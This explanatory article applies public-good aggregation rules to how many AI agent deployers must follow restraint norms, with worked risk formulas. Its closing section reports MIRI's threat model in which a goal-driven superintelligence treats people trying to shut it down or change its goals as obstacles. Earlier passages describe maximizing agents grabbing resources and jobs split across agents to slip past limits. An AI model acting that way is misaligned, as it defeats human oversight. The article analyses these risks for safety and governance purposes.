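# How many must comply? Weakest-link, summation and best-shot risk in restraint norms for AI agents

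## What are weakest-link, summation and best-shot risks, and what is a restraint norm for AI agents?

An AI agent is a program that works toward a goal over many steps on its own, using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment card. Its deployer is the person, firm or state that starts it and chooses its goal and permissions. A restraint norm for AI agents is a rule or shared expectation that deployers give each agent a limited goal, limited resources and a stopping point. People who favor restraint fear that a very capable agent with an open-ended goal could do damage on a global scale, harming careful deployers as well as careless ones. No norm gets perfect obedience, so the value of a restraint norm depends largely on what happens when many deployers follow it and some do not. Economists studied problems of this kind long before anyone built an AI agent.

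### Public goods, and three ways of adding up

These categories start from the idea of a public good, which is something nobody can be excluded from and which one person's use does not diminish. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 paper by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives a stable climate and a low risk of world war as examples. Safety from a global catastrophe is also a public good. Ocean fish stocks are not, because fishing uses them up, and neither are satellite networks, because their owners can shut people out. Public goods tend to run short because each person enjoys them whether or not they contribute, and so has a reason to leave contributing to others, which economists call free riding. According to Blomquist and colleagues, an AI company bears the costs of its safety measures while most of the benefit goes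 to outsiders. Restraint has the same structure, because a firm that gives its agent an unlimited goal keeps any extra profit while everyone on earth shares the risk.

In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, pointed out that individual contributions can determine the total supply of a public good in several ways. Economists had traditionally assumed that the total was the sum of the contributions. Hirshleifer called the rule for combining contributions into a total the "social composition function"; a plainer name is "aggregation rule".

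Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the level of safety for everyone. Hirshleifer illustrated it with a flat, round island called Anarchia. Each citizen owns a wedge of land running from the center to the sea and decides how high to build the dyke along their stretch of coast. When a storm comes, the sea gets in over the lowest dyke and floods everyone. The island's protection is therefore X = min(x_i), where x_i is the height of citizen i's dyke.

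Under summation, X = Σx_i, each contribution adds its own amount to the total. City air works roughly this way. A driver who leaves the car at home keeps one car's exhaust out of the air whether or not the neighbors drive.

The remaining rule is best-shot, X = max(x_i), where only the largest contribution matters. A party of lost hikers needs one person who can read a map, and the second-best map reader adds nothing. In Hirshleifer's own example, a ring of missile batteries around a city all fire at a single incoming nuclear missile, and one hit is enough to save the city.

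The weakest-link, summation and best-shot rules can give different results from the same contributions, for example when nine people contribute 3 units each and a tenth contributes 1.

| Rule | Total at the start | If the tenth person adds 1 | If one of the nine adds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link, X = min(x_i) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Summation, X = Σx_i | 28 | 29 | 29 |
| Best-shot, X = max(x_i) | 3 | 3 | 4 |

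If one of ten contributors does less than the other nine, their extra effort is wasted under weakest-link until the tenth does more, while under best-shot the tenth's effort is wasted. Anyone trying to improve the overall result therefore has to know which rule applies before deciding whom to pressure. The rule also affects how tempting it is to shirk. Hirshleifer expected less free riding under weakest-link than under summation, and economists later tested this prediction in the laboratory.

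Most real hazards probably sit somewhere between these cases. A short correction to the 1983 article, Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, contains a formula for the space between two of them. Rank the contributions from smallest to largest and give each a weight:

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_I x_I

where I is the number of people. If every weight is 1, this is summation. If the first weight is 1 and the rest are 0, it is weakest-link. Weights that start at 1 and shrink gradually describe a community in which the least careful member matters most and the others still matter somewhat. Anarchia itself would look like that if the storm were short: one low dyke lets in some water, two let in more, and the height of the second-lowest dyke starts to count. (Putting all the weight on the largest contribution gives best-shot, though that falls outside the "descending-weight" family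 Hirshleifer had in mind.) So whether a risk is weakest-link can have an answer of "mostly", and how far it leans that way is a matter of fact about the hazard.

### One task, two agents

A deployer's contribution under a restraint norm is a choice about how to set up its agents. Suppose the owner of an online tea shop wants an agent to raise sales.

One way to set up the tea shop's agent is to tell it to raise sales as much as it can, and to give it the company card, permission to open new accounts and hire freelancers, and no end date. This is a maximizing agent, which pursues as much of its goal as it can get and treats no level of sales as enough. More advertising money always helps a little, as do more customer data, more computing power and more time before anyone switches the agent off. These instructions alone don't make the tea shop dangerous, since a weak agent will mostly annoy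 people with email. But they set no point at which more ability, money or influence stops being useful, so how far the agent goes depends entirely on how capable it is.

The other way is to ask for April orders 5 percent above March's. The agent may spend up to $2,000 from one advertising account and may write to existing customers once a week. It stops on April 30 or when it reaches the target, whichever comes first, and sends the owner a report. An agent with limits like these is a bounded agent. The owner gives up some sales, which a competitor with a maximizing agent may pick up.

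The line between bounded and maximizing agents is harder to draw than the tea shop example suggests. An agent told to make as sure as possible of the 5 percent can always do more to raise its chances, even though the target is modest. "Well enough" therefore has to cover how sure the agent needs to be as well as how much it sells. Deployers can also split an unlimited job into limited pieces. One agent is told to write a plan for maximizing profit, a task that ends when the document is finished, and another is told to carry out whatever the plan contains. Each agent passes as bounded by itself, but together they amount to a maximizing agent, which a norm applied to each agent separately would fail to cover.

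### Restraint in a published rulebook

Parts of a restraint norm already exist in the documents that AI companies publish about how their models should behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which covers the models behind ChatGPT and those that outside developers build on. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), compares the version of October 29, 2026 with the previous one from August. OpenAI ranks the document's instructions by authority. This ranking matters a good deal for restraint because nobody in a conversation can override a "Root" instruction, whereas a user can lift a "User" instruction by explicitly asking for something else.

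OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity is its most open-ended goal, since no amount of benefit would ever be enough. OpenAI explains in *our approach to the model spec* that this is "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". Models are instead to follow the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users, even where some people would disagree with the result. The October text takes a similar position on private judgment. Mowshowitz (2026), in the commentary *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's warning that a model which privately decides what somebody "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI also tells the model in the new version not to get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. This addresses splitting a job between agents to avoid a limit, at least where the deployer has set one.

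OpenAI became stricter on oversight. 日本時事新聞 reports that a new Root-level principle requires the model to cooperate when people with authority monitor, correct, replace or shut it down, and to obey an order to pause or abandon a task. The model may not hide relevant information or evade monitoring, directly or indirectly. The duty also covers human control over future models. The August version already barred the model from aiming to evade shutdown, but had no separate section on cooperating with oversight. OpenAI's reason is that the model's judgment can be wrong even when the model is confident. OpenAI's announcement of the revision, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, pairs wider room for judgment with "remaining faithful to human intent and oversight".

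On scope and resources, the change went the other way. The principle that the model should control and communicate its side effects moved from Root to User. The model still needs explicit and specific permission for effects that burden the user well beyond what the request implies, or that harm other people beyond what social norms allow, but a user can now give that permission. The model should also explain trade-offs between cost, speed and quality where that is useful. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but he also reports the opinion of Claude Opus, a rival company's model, that it makes no practical difference because users could already do this. OpenAI did not change its red lines, which users cannot override. One of them, in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), is "Humanity should be in control of how AI is used".

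The Model Spec combines a firm rule about stopping when a person says stop with a default about footprint that the deployer can switch off. Neither requires the tea shop's owner to name a sales figure at which the work is done. A full restraint norm would require the deployer to do so. The Model Spec also applies only to OpenAI's own models, and OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" it, a point it repeated in the 2026 text. A deployer who picks a model because of its published rules may therefore get less restraint than the rules describe.

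Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models with OpenAI's preference for rules of action. This difference affects how easily anyone can measure compliance with a norm. An inspector with access to the records can check whether an agent stopped at $2,000, but checking whether it has a restrained character is much harder. If nobody can tell which deployers are complying, the norm has no meaningful compliance rate.

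Restraint norms also differ from limits on capability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, calls for capability limits and gives reasons to "place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Such limits restrict what a developer may build, whereas a restraint norm restricts what a deployer may ask an agent to do. A restraint norm would still be useful under a capability limit, since an agent well short of superintelligence can be given a goal with no end.

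### From dykes to deployers

In Hirshleifer's terms, the public good is the absence of a catastrophe, and the contribution is restraint. A dyke can be any height, but a deployer often either follows a norm or doesn't, so let x_i be 1 if deployer i complies and 0 if deployer i is a defector, someone who runs a maximizing agent, which the norm forbids. The compliance rate c is the share of deployers who comply. With 1,000 deployers and a compliance rate of 99 percent, ten defectors remain. Under summation the total is 990 out of a possible 1,000, but under weakest-link the result is 0, the same as if all 1,000 had defected.

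Best-shot makes little sense for restraint, because one careful deployer does not protect the world from 999 careless ones. It makes more sense for defense, where a single good enough defense might protect everybody. A weakest-link problem in safety is also a best-shot problem in danger. If d_i = 1 − x_i is the danger from deployer i, then min(x_i) = 1 − max(d_i), so the least careful deployer, who decides the outcome, is also the most dangerous one.

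The analogy is imperfect in one respect, which is the source of much of the disagreement about restraint. On Anarchia, a dyke that is too low always lets the sea in, but a defector's agent might never try anything catastrophic, might try and fail, or might be stopped by someone. Setting X to 0 at the first defector treats "could cause a catastrophe" as if it meant "will". It is better to give each defector a risk, p, the probability that its agent causes a catastrophe in a year. If p is close to 1, the first defector makes a catastrophe almost certain, and Hirshleifer's island is a fair model. If p is one in a million, the first defector adds very little danger, the second adds about as much again, and over a wide range the danger grows almost in proportion to the number of defectors. This makes it behave like a summation problem, even though every one of those agents could cause a catastrophe.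 The level of compliance needed for a given p can be worked out with fairly simple probability.

Counting deployers equally also hides how much their risks differ. Blomquist and colleagues observe that a handful of countries may be the origin of most of the risk while everyone bears the consequences, and they worry that talk of a global public good could blur the responsibility of the leading developers. A compliance rate can do the same, because it counts a tea shop and a state with its own data centers as one deployer each, though nobody thinks they carry the same p. Ninety-nine percent compliance leaves more risk if the missing 1 percent includes the state than if it is ten tea shops.

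Blomquist and colleagues apply Hirshleifer's three rules to different kinds of AI safety work. They treat common standards for assessing safety as aggregate effort, and compare them to the phase-out of aerosol gases that damaged the ozone layer. They treat basic safety capacity and monitoring as weakest-link, because every jurisdiction that develops or deploys AI needs them, much as disease surveillance has to cover every country. They treat breakthroughs such as formal verification (proving mathematically that software meets its specification) as best-shot, and suggest concentrating resources on a few hard technical problems and then making sure the results spread.

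This is a sensible way to divide up a budget, but it gives no compliance rate for any category, and each category seems to fit its label less neatly once the question is compliance. Blomquist and colleagues put monitoring under weakest-link because "unsafe AI development in any location could generate risks for all". That shows that everyone is exposed, but not that one lapse is decisive. Most outbreaks that surveillance misses burn out locally, and each extra blind spot gives a disease another chance to spread, so the risk is closer to a sum. Ozone damage depends on the total released, and any country's cut should help in proportion, yet Blomquist and colleagues still want broad participation because of "regulatory flight", the movement of developers to places with looser rules. If a deployer who has to shut down in one country reopens next door, partial compliance achieves less than the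 sum suggests. For breakthroughs, one laboratory may be enough to discover a safety technique, but the technique protects people only where deployers use it, so compliance still matters.

Naming the rule is therefore not enough to determine how many deployers must comply for the world to be acceptably safe. Someone who warns that a single maximizing agent could end civilization is saying how bad the outcome would be and implying that p is greater than zero. The number who must comply also depends on how large p is, how many defectors remain, and how much risk per year people will accept.

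## How much compliance does each kind of risk demand?

Suppose every defector's agent has the same probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and that the agents succeed or fail independently of each other. One defector then gets through the year without a catastrophe with probability 1 − p, two defectors with probability (1 − p)², and D defectors with probability (1 − p)^D. The yearly risk, meaning the probability that at least one of them causes a catastrophe, is whatever remains:

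P = 1 − (1 − p)^D, with D = (1 − c)N

where N is the number of deployers and c the compliance rate. Take 1,000 deployers and a p of 1 percent. These inputs are illustrative, and so is every other value of p, N and D that follows, because nobody knows the real ones. If no one complies, a catastrophe within the year is practically certain. At 90 percent compliance 100 defectors remain, and the risk is still 63 percent. At 99 percent it is 9.6 percent, and at 99.9 percent, with a single defector left, it is 1 percent. A norm that nine deployers in ten follow would count as a success in most areas of life, and here it leaves the world with worse than even odds.

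Additive harm, by contrast, falls in proportion to the number of defectors. If each of D defectors does a fixed amount of damage h per year, the total is H = hD. Suppose each maximizing agent costs other people $1 million a year. A thousand of them cost $1 billion a year, but if 900 comply, the remaining hundred cost $100 million. So 90 percent compliance removes 90 percent of the harm, and the last few holdouts matter little.

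### When one agent is enough and partial compliance still works

The 63 percent depends on the choice of p, so we can't conclude from it that catastrophes in general need near-perfect compliance and additive harms do not. The table adds a second case, in which each defector's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe is 0.001 percent, or one in 100,000.

| Compliance | Defectors left | Yearly risk, p = 1% | Yearly risk, p = 0.001% | Additive harm left |
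|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | almost 100% | 1.0% | 100% |
| 50% | 500 | 99.3% | 0.5% | 50% |
| 90% | 100 | 63% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 99% | 10 | 9.6% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 1.0% | 0.001% | 0.1% |

In both risk columns a single agent can end civilization, but with the smaller p the risk is proportional to the number of defectors, as additive harm is. If half the deployers comply, the risk halves, and if 90 percent comply, it falls by 90 percent.

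The reason is visible if the formula is multiplied out:

P = pD − ½D(D − 1)p² + …

The first term adds p for each defector. The second corrects for double counting, since a year in which two defectors would each have caused a catastrophe counts only once. When pD is small, such years are rare and the first term is nearly exact. At pD = 0.1, it gives 10 percent, and the exact figure is 9.6 percent. When pD is large, most catastrophes are redundant. With 1,000 defectors at 1 percent each, pD is 10, so about ten defectors would succeed in an average year if the first catastrophe did not prevent the others. Removing one of those 1,000 defectors lowers the yearly risk by less than one in a million, while removing one when only ten remain lowers it by almost a full percentage point.

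Partial compliance cuts the yearly risk in proportion when pD is well below 1. When pD starts well above 1, early compliance barely lowers the yearly risk, and most of the reduction comes after pD has fallen to about 1.

Pure weakest-link risk is the limit p = 1, where any defector's agent is certain to cause a catastrophe. The chance of avoiding one, (1 − p)^D, is then zero if there is even one defector. Hirshleifer describes weakest-link situations as ones where each individual has a veto over the total. A defector whose agent has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe has much less power than a veto, and one whose agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance has even less.

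When defectors pose unequal risks, the product of (1 − p_i) over all defectors replaces (1 − p)^D, and the sum of their individual risks replaces pD. If a defecting state poses a yearly risk of 5 percent and 99 defecting tea shops pose one in a million each, compliance by all 99 tea shops lowers the total yearly risk only from 5.01 percent to 5 percent. Defectors are also unlikely to be a random sample of deployers, because those with the most to gain from an unlimited agent have the strongest reason to ignore the norm. Some of them will also have the most capable agents.

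### Counting defectors instead of percentages

The compliance rate enters the formula only through D, the number of defectors. Ninety-nine percent compliance leaves ten defectors in a population of 1,000 but 10,000 in a population of a million. If p, each defector's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, is 1 percent, the yearly risk of catastrophe is 9.6 percent in the smaller population, while in the larger one catastrophe is nearly certain.

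Anyone setting a target for compliance can therefore work backwards. If R is the highest yearly risk people will accept, the number of defectors they can tolerate is

D ≤ ln(1 − R) / ln(1 − p), or roughly R/p when both are small

and the compliance rate they need is about 1 − R/(pN). For a limit of 1 percent a year this gives:

| Per-defector risk p | Defectors tolerable | Compliance needed, N = 1,000 | Compliance needed, N = 1 million |
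|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 1 | 99.9% | 99.9999% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 99% | 99.999% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90% | 99.99% |
| 0.001% | 1,005 | 0% | 99.9% |

A limit of 1 percent a year is generous, since it compounds to a 63 percent chance of catastrophe over a century. A limit of 0.1 percent cuts the tolerable number of defectors about tenfold in every row.

The bottom row shows how much the number of deployers matters. With a p of one in 100,000 and 1,000 deployers, the risk stays within the limit even if nobody complies. With a million deployers and the same agents, 999 in every 1,000 have to comply. A million deployers at this p pose almost exactly the same yearly risk at every compliance rate as 1,000 deployers at a p of 1 percent, because pN is 10 in both cases. A compliance rate that is high enough while capable agents are expensive and rare can therefore become too low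 as they get cheaper and more common, even if no single agent becomes more dangerous.

### Between the weakest link and the sum

Economists have a general formula for the ground between Hirshleifer's rules. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, combine contributions as

X = (Σx_i^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where the number ρ (rho) sets how contributions substitute for one another. At ρ = 1 the formula is the ordinary sum. As ρ goes to minus infinity it approaches the minimum, and as ρ goes to plus infinity it approaches the maximum. Values below 1 give "weaker-link" goods, where the lowest contributions matter most but the others still count.

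In the earlier example, nine people contribute 3 units each and a tenth contributes 1. With ρ = −1, an extra unit from the tenth is worth nearly seven times as much as an extra unit from one of the nine.

Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, write that the pure extremes are uncommon among the problems countries face together. Their weaker-link examples include eradicating pests, protecting networked computers from viruses, and enforcing treaties, which resembles holding deployers to a norm. Burnett (2006), in *Introductions of Invasive Species*, also treats keeping out foreign species as a weaker-link problem. A region that inspects cargo more carefully than its laxest neighbor still benefits, but each further increase in care adds less.

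If deployers either comply or don't, this formula has no intermediate case when ρ is negative. Cornes and Hartley set the total at zero if any contribution is zero, so one complete defector reduces everyone's safety to zero at ρ = −1, just as under strict weakest-link. An intermediate case requires degrees of restraint, so that a deployer who caps an agent's budget but not its running time contributes, say, one half.

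Values of ρ between 0 and 1 don't have this problem. If a share c of deployers contribute 1 and the rest contribute 0, the formula gives c^(1/ρ) as a fraction of its maximum. At ρ = 0.5, 90 percent compliance yields 81 percent of full safety. At ρ = 0.1, it yields only 35 percent, and 99 percent compliance yields 90 percent. These last two figures are close to the 37 and 90 percent chances of getting through a year without a catastrophe when there are 1,000 deployers and p is 1 percent. They are close because, near full compliance, c^(1/ρ) is approximately e^(−(1−c)/ρ) and the chance of a safe year is approximately e^(−pN(1−c)). The two approximations are equal when ρ = 1/(pN), which is 0.1 in this case.

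A catastrophe that any one agent could cause can therefore be a weaker-link problem of a definite strength, which depends on both the technology and the number of deployers. With 1,000 deployers, raising p from 1 to 10 percent lowers ρ from 0.1 to about 0.01, much closer to a rule under which one lapse removes all safety. The translation works only near full compliance. With no compliers, the formula gives zero safety, but the true chance of a safe year might be 99 percent if p is tiny. For small risks, it is simpler to work with pD directly.

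### Fewer defectors buy delay

Whether a yearly risk of 63 percent counts as failure depends partly on the choice of a year as the period. Over a week, the same 1,000 defectors, each at 1 percent a year, together carry a risk of about 18 percent, and halving their number nearly halves the risk. The yearly probability levels off as defectors increase because it cannot exceed 1, but the underlying rate of catastrophes, roughly pD per year, falls by the same amount with each defector who starts to comply.

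The expected waiting time is the inverse of that rate, about 1/(pD) years. With p at 1 percent, it is about five weeks for 1,000 defectors, a year for 100, ten years for ten, and a century for one. Going from no compliance to 90 percent barely improves the odds of getting through a decade, but it multiplies the expected time by ten. The value of the extra time depends on what people can do with it, such as building defenses or finding ways to make even maximizing agents safe.

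The closest published relative of this calculation comes from a paper about extraterrestrials. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, wanted to estimate how long a civilization lasts once many of its members can destroy it. In this model, which a journal published in 2019, E entities each hold a means of ending civilization and each has a probability P of using it in any year, by intent or by accident. They act independently, and the first use ends everything. The chance of surviving y years is

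C(y) = (1 − P)^(Ey)

For a single year, 1 − C is the compliance formula with E in place of D. Sotos was thinking mainly of engineered diseases, but notes that machine intelligences with the same power would also count toward E.

Sotos finds that the median survival time is about 0.7/(EP) years and that the mean is always below 1/(EP). A few civilizations that last very long pull the mean above the median, so planning around the mean understates the risk. The cumulative risk reaches 5 percent in less than a thirteenth of the median time. If ten defectors each have a 1 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the mean wait is ten years and the median is about seven, but the chance of catastrophe passes 5 percent after six months.

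The larger the group, the less risk each person can pose if the total is to stay low. Sotos puts E at about 2 for the nuclear age, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. A median survival of 1,000 years then requires a yearly P of no more than 0.035 percent for each leader. To gauge how many people might one day be able to misuse biotechnology, Sotos counted researchers who had published on genetic techniques over eight years and found about 180,000 with five or more papers. If E reached a million, limiting the risk over ten years to 1 percent would require a P below one in a billion, which Sotos calls "perhaps an impossibility, given human nature".

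One of the model's assumptions that matters for AI agents is that E, the number of dangerous entities, stays constant. Sotos calculates that if E grows by 1 percent a year, a median survival of 600 years shrinks to about 190. AI agents could spread much faster. If ten defectors each had a 1 percent chance per year of causing a disaster, and their number doubled every year, the median wait would fall from seven years to two and a half. When the population grows and the compliance rate stays fixed, the number of defectors grows too, so the same rate delays disaster by less each year.

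The other assumption is that one trigger is always enough. Sotos contrasts this with a 2013 model by Cooper, in which 10 billion people each have a one in 10 million yearly chance of releasing a disease that kills about half the population. That is around a thousand releases in the first year, but Cooper's mean time to extinction was 8,000 years, presumably because the number of people who might release the next disease shrinks with the population. The estimate can therefore change greatly when each event kills only part of the population. Sotos also considers the opposite extreme, in which a single entity has P = 1 because it acquires the technology in order to use it. Expected survival then drops to nothing, whatever the other entities do.

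### Defectors who run the same model

Sotos's formula treats entities as acting independently, and so far this section has treated defectors the same way. This is probably the formula's weakest assumption, because many deployers rent their agents' underlying model from the same few companies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, puts the combined market share of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at 80 percent and warns that a flaw in one company's model could quickly reach every application built on it. It adds that each company keeps several families of models, which fail in different ways, so the danger is smaller than the market share alone suggests.

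Nuclear engineers have long had to deal with this problem. The IAEA, the international atomic energy agency, defines common cause failures as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". Two backup pumps give less protection than their separate failure rates suggest if the same flood can stop both. A standard way to handle it is to assign a fraction β (beta) of each component's failures to shared causes and treat the rest as independent. Applied to defectors, with each one's total risk held at about p, this gives

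P = 1 − (1 − βp)(1 − (1 − β)p)^D

| Defectors left | Independent (β = 0) | Half shared (β = 0.5) | Fully shared (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 99.3% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 40% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 5.4% | 1% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

(All with p = 1 percent.)

Shared failures make a catastrophe in any given year less likely, because the failures cluster in the same years and leave more years with none. They also make partial compliance less useful. If all defectors run one model and it fails everywhere at once or not at all, cutting their number from 1,000 to one does not reduce the risk. Only the last defector's compliance would. Total dependence between failures therefore produces a weakest-link pattern even though p is only 1 percent.

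In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) reach a gloomier conclusion about shared models because they measure a different quantity, the average harm per agent in the worst cases. They give each agent its own random harm plus a share of a common shock from the foundation model, the large general-purpose model the agents are built on. As the number of agents grows, the individual harms average out but the common shock does not, so the average harm in the worst cases stays above a floor however many agents are added. This is the right quantity for a bank regulator, because a thousand simultaneous losses are much worse than a thousand scattered ones. Whether harms happen together matters less when there is no recovering from even one catastrophe.

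However, holding p fixed may understate the risk from shared models. A thousand agents that fail on the same day could together do something that none of them could do alone, which would make the risk of a catastrophe from the shared event higher than any one agent's p. This would be a threshold risk, where harm becomes severe only past a certain level of defection. A flaw in the model could also make agents ignore their limits. Compliant deployers' agents would then become maximizing agents too, so counting only defectors would understate the number of maximizing agents.

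Different AI systems often fail together on ordinary tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, when random guessing would give 33 percent. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even across companies. If that pattern continues, models will become less independent as they improve. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical among human forecasters.

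*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) tests the independence formula more directly. It repeats a 1986 study in which 27 programmers separately wrote software to the same specification, but replaces the programmers with AI coding agents using various models and three programming languages. Forty-eight of the agents' programs passed an initial screening, and the researchers ran each on the same million test cases. Independence predicted about 115 cases in which two or more programs would fail together, but there were 429. Many of the faulty programs contained the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points where the task called for the smallest circle around them, and changing the agent or the language did not remove the overlap. The failures still differed enough that having three programs vote on each answer cut the average number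 of failures from 387 to 131.

These results concern exam questions, forecasts and geometry, and shared errors about circles are weak evidence of a shared tendency to seize resources. Still, the results make full independence a poor default assumption, and because the overlap was partial, full sharing looks wrong too. The middle column of the table is probably the best guide, though no one has estimated β for anything resembling a catastrophe. In that column, 90 percent compliance leaves a 40 percent yearly risk, so partial compliance still falls well short when p is 1 percent.

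### When nobody knows p

Everything so far treats p as known, while informed people disagree about it by several orders of magnitude. Suppose someone gives a 30 percent chance to p being 1 percent and a 70 percent chance to its being 0.001 percent. The overall risk is the weighted average of the two risk columns from the first table. With 1,000 deployers and independent failures, the figures are:

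| Compliance | If p = 1% | If p = 0.001% | Overall yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | almost 100% | 1.0% | 31% |
| 90% | 63% | 0.1% | 19% |
| 99% | 9.6% | 0.01% | 3% |
| 99.9% | 1.0% | 0.001% | 0.3% |

Ninety percent compliance removes a bit more than a third of the risk, and 99 percent removes about nine-tenths. Nearly all of the risk in every row comes from the pessimistic case, where p is 1 percent. Someone who thinks there is a 70 percent chance that p is tiny and a 30 percent chance that it is 1 percent should therefore want almost the same compliance rate as someone convinced that it is 1 percent. The 70 percent chance of a tiny p lowers the risk but hardly changes how it responds to compliance. Reductions become proportional again only if the high value is so improbable that, with no compliance, it contributes less risk than the low one, which here means a chance below about 1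 percent.

The yearly risk at zero compliance is 31 percent when the formula is applied to each possible value of p and the results are averaged. Averaging p first gives 0.3 percent, and putting that into the formula gives a risk of 95 percent. That figure is too high because the uncertainty is shared, so either all the defectors are dangerous or hardly any are. Sotos observes that spreading P around its average shortens a civilization's expected survival. This holds when some entities are reckless and others careful. When they all have the same unknown p, the spread instead lowers the risk for the first year.

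Because the uncertainty about p is shared, a quiet year is evidence that p is low. If 1,000 defectors ran maximizing agents for a year and nothing happened, the chance that p is 1 percent would fall from 30 percent to about one in 50,000. A quiet year with 100 defectors would lower it only to 14 percent, and one with ten defectors to 28 percent. High compliance therefore makes people safer but leaves them with less evidence about whether they needed it. A quiet year is also much weaker evidence about next year's agents if they are more capable, because their p may be higher.

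## Could a single unrestrained AI agent cause a catastrophe?

Any estimate of p, the chance that one defector's agent causes a catastrophe in a year, depends on a judgment about how much damage one actor can do with a given technology. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (useful) or gray (a mixed blessing), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball, and that drawing it will almost certainly devastate civilization unless states become far better at policing and at governing together. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis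 is true, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

The paper sorts black balls by who does the damage and why. In a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that a few people with terrible motives are enough. The example is a world of "easy nukes", where anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Hardly anyone would want to, but when everyone can, some will. In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors have the means of mass destruction and also a reason to use it, as the Cold War superpowers would have had if striking first had been safe. Type-2b covers a great many actors who each do slight damage that adds up to devastation, as in a much worse version of global warming. (There is also a Type-0, an accident nobody foresees, such as a physics experiment that destroys the planet. A norm would be no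 help there, because even perfectly coordinated people would have gone ahead.)

Maximizing agents don't fit neatly into any of these types. They look like Type-1 if they are cheap and widely available, but Type-1 requires people who want destruction, and the owner of a tea shop only wants to sell tea. A closer match is Bostrom's example in which the physicists of the Manhattan Project calculate a 1 percent chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and need ten more years to settle the question. None of them would have wanted the disaster, but they might have tested the bomb anyway for fear that Germany would build one first. Bostrom counts this as Type-2a, with a harm that is a risk rather than a certainty.

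A firm that runs a maximizing agent because its competitors do is in much the same position. But Type-2a concerns a few powerful actors, while anyone with a payment card may be able to rent an agent. Among a million deployers, only a handful might ignore a restraint norm out of apocalyptic motives, but hundreds of thousands could do so for ordinary commercial reasons.

### Moderately easy bombs and moderately easy plagues

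The less destructive a technology is, the easier it has to be to make before it threatens civilization. Bostrom illustrates this with two imaginary cases. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people working for a year can build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. That might not be a civilizational vulnerability, since most cities would probably escape, although a well-funded terrorist group would become much more dangerous. In "moderately easy bio-doom", a similar team working for a year can produce a biological agent that can kill billions in a single release. Bostrom expects a civilization in this second case to last only a few years.

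The two worlds can have the same number of groups trying, with the same chance of success. Suppose ten groups succeed in each. In the world where each success is a bomb that kills 100,000 people, a million die. That is less than a thousandth of the 1.2 billion deaths needed to meet the 15 percent bar, which would take about 12,000 bombs. In the other world, the first success is enough to meet the bar.

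"Easy nukes" is a Type-1 vulnerability because hundreds of people would each destroy a city, even though none of them could destroy civilization alone. Type-1 therefore includes both catastrophes that one actor can cause, such as a plague, and catastrophes that result from the combined harm of many actors. An AI agent that could at worst loot a bank belongs in the second group, since its copies could cause a catastrophe only if they looted enough banks between them. The per-defector risk p covers only agents that could each cause a catastrophe alone.

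### The argument that one superintelligence is enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) are the best-known defenders of the view that a single uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone. They argue for it in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *The Problem*, a MIRI essay written mainly by Rob Bensinger and reviewed by both of them, presents the institute's case about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90 percent unless governments respond aggressively.

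MIRI sees no reason for AI to stop at the level of the best human scientists, since transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and a system can be given ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. In its essay, MIRI asks readers to picture, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed, doing about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI concedes that experiments would slow them down, but argues that they could plan around slow tests as designers of space probes do. It compares humanity's position to that of an 11th-century army facing a 21st-century one.

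The argument also needs persistent goals, because ability alone would hurt nobody. MIRI's example is Stockfish, a chess program that always plays to win and changes its plan whenever a move blocks it. Long and difficult jobs in the real world require the same persistence. People who try to switch off such a system or change its goal are obstacles to it, even if it has no survival instinct, because it can't finish its job once it is off.

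MIRI also expects the goals to be the wrong ones. Developers adjust a system until its behavior looks right, but they can't choose or read the goals that form inside. Similarly, natural selection favored humans who left many descendants, but it produced a taste for sweet and fatty food that now keeps people buying junk food.

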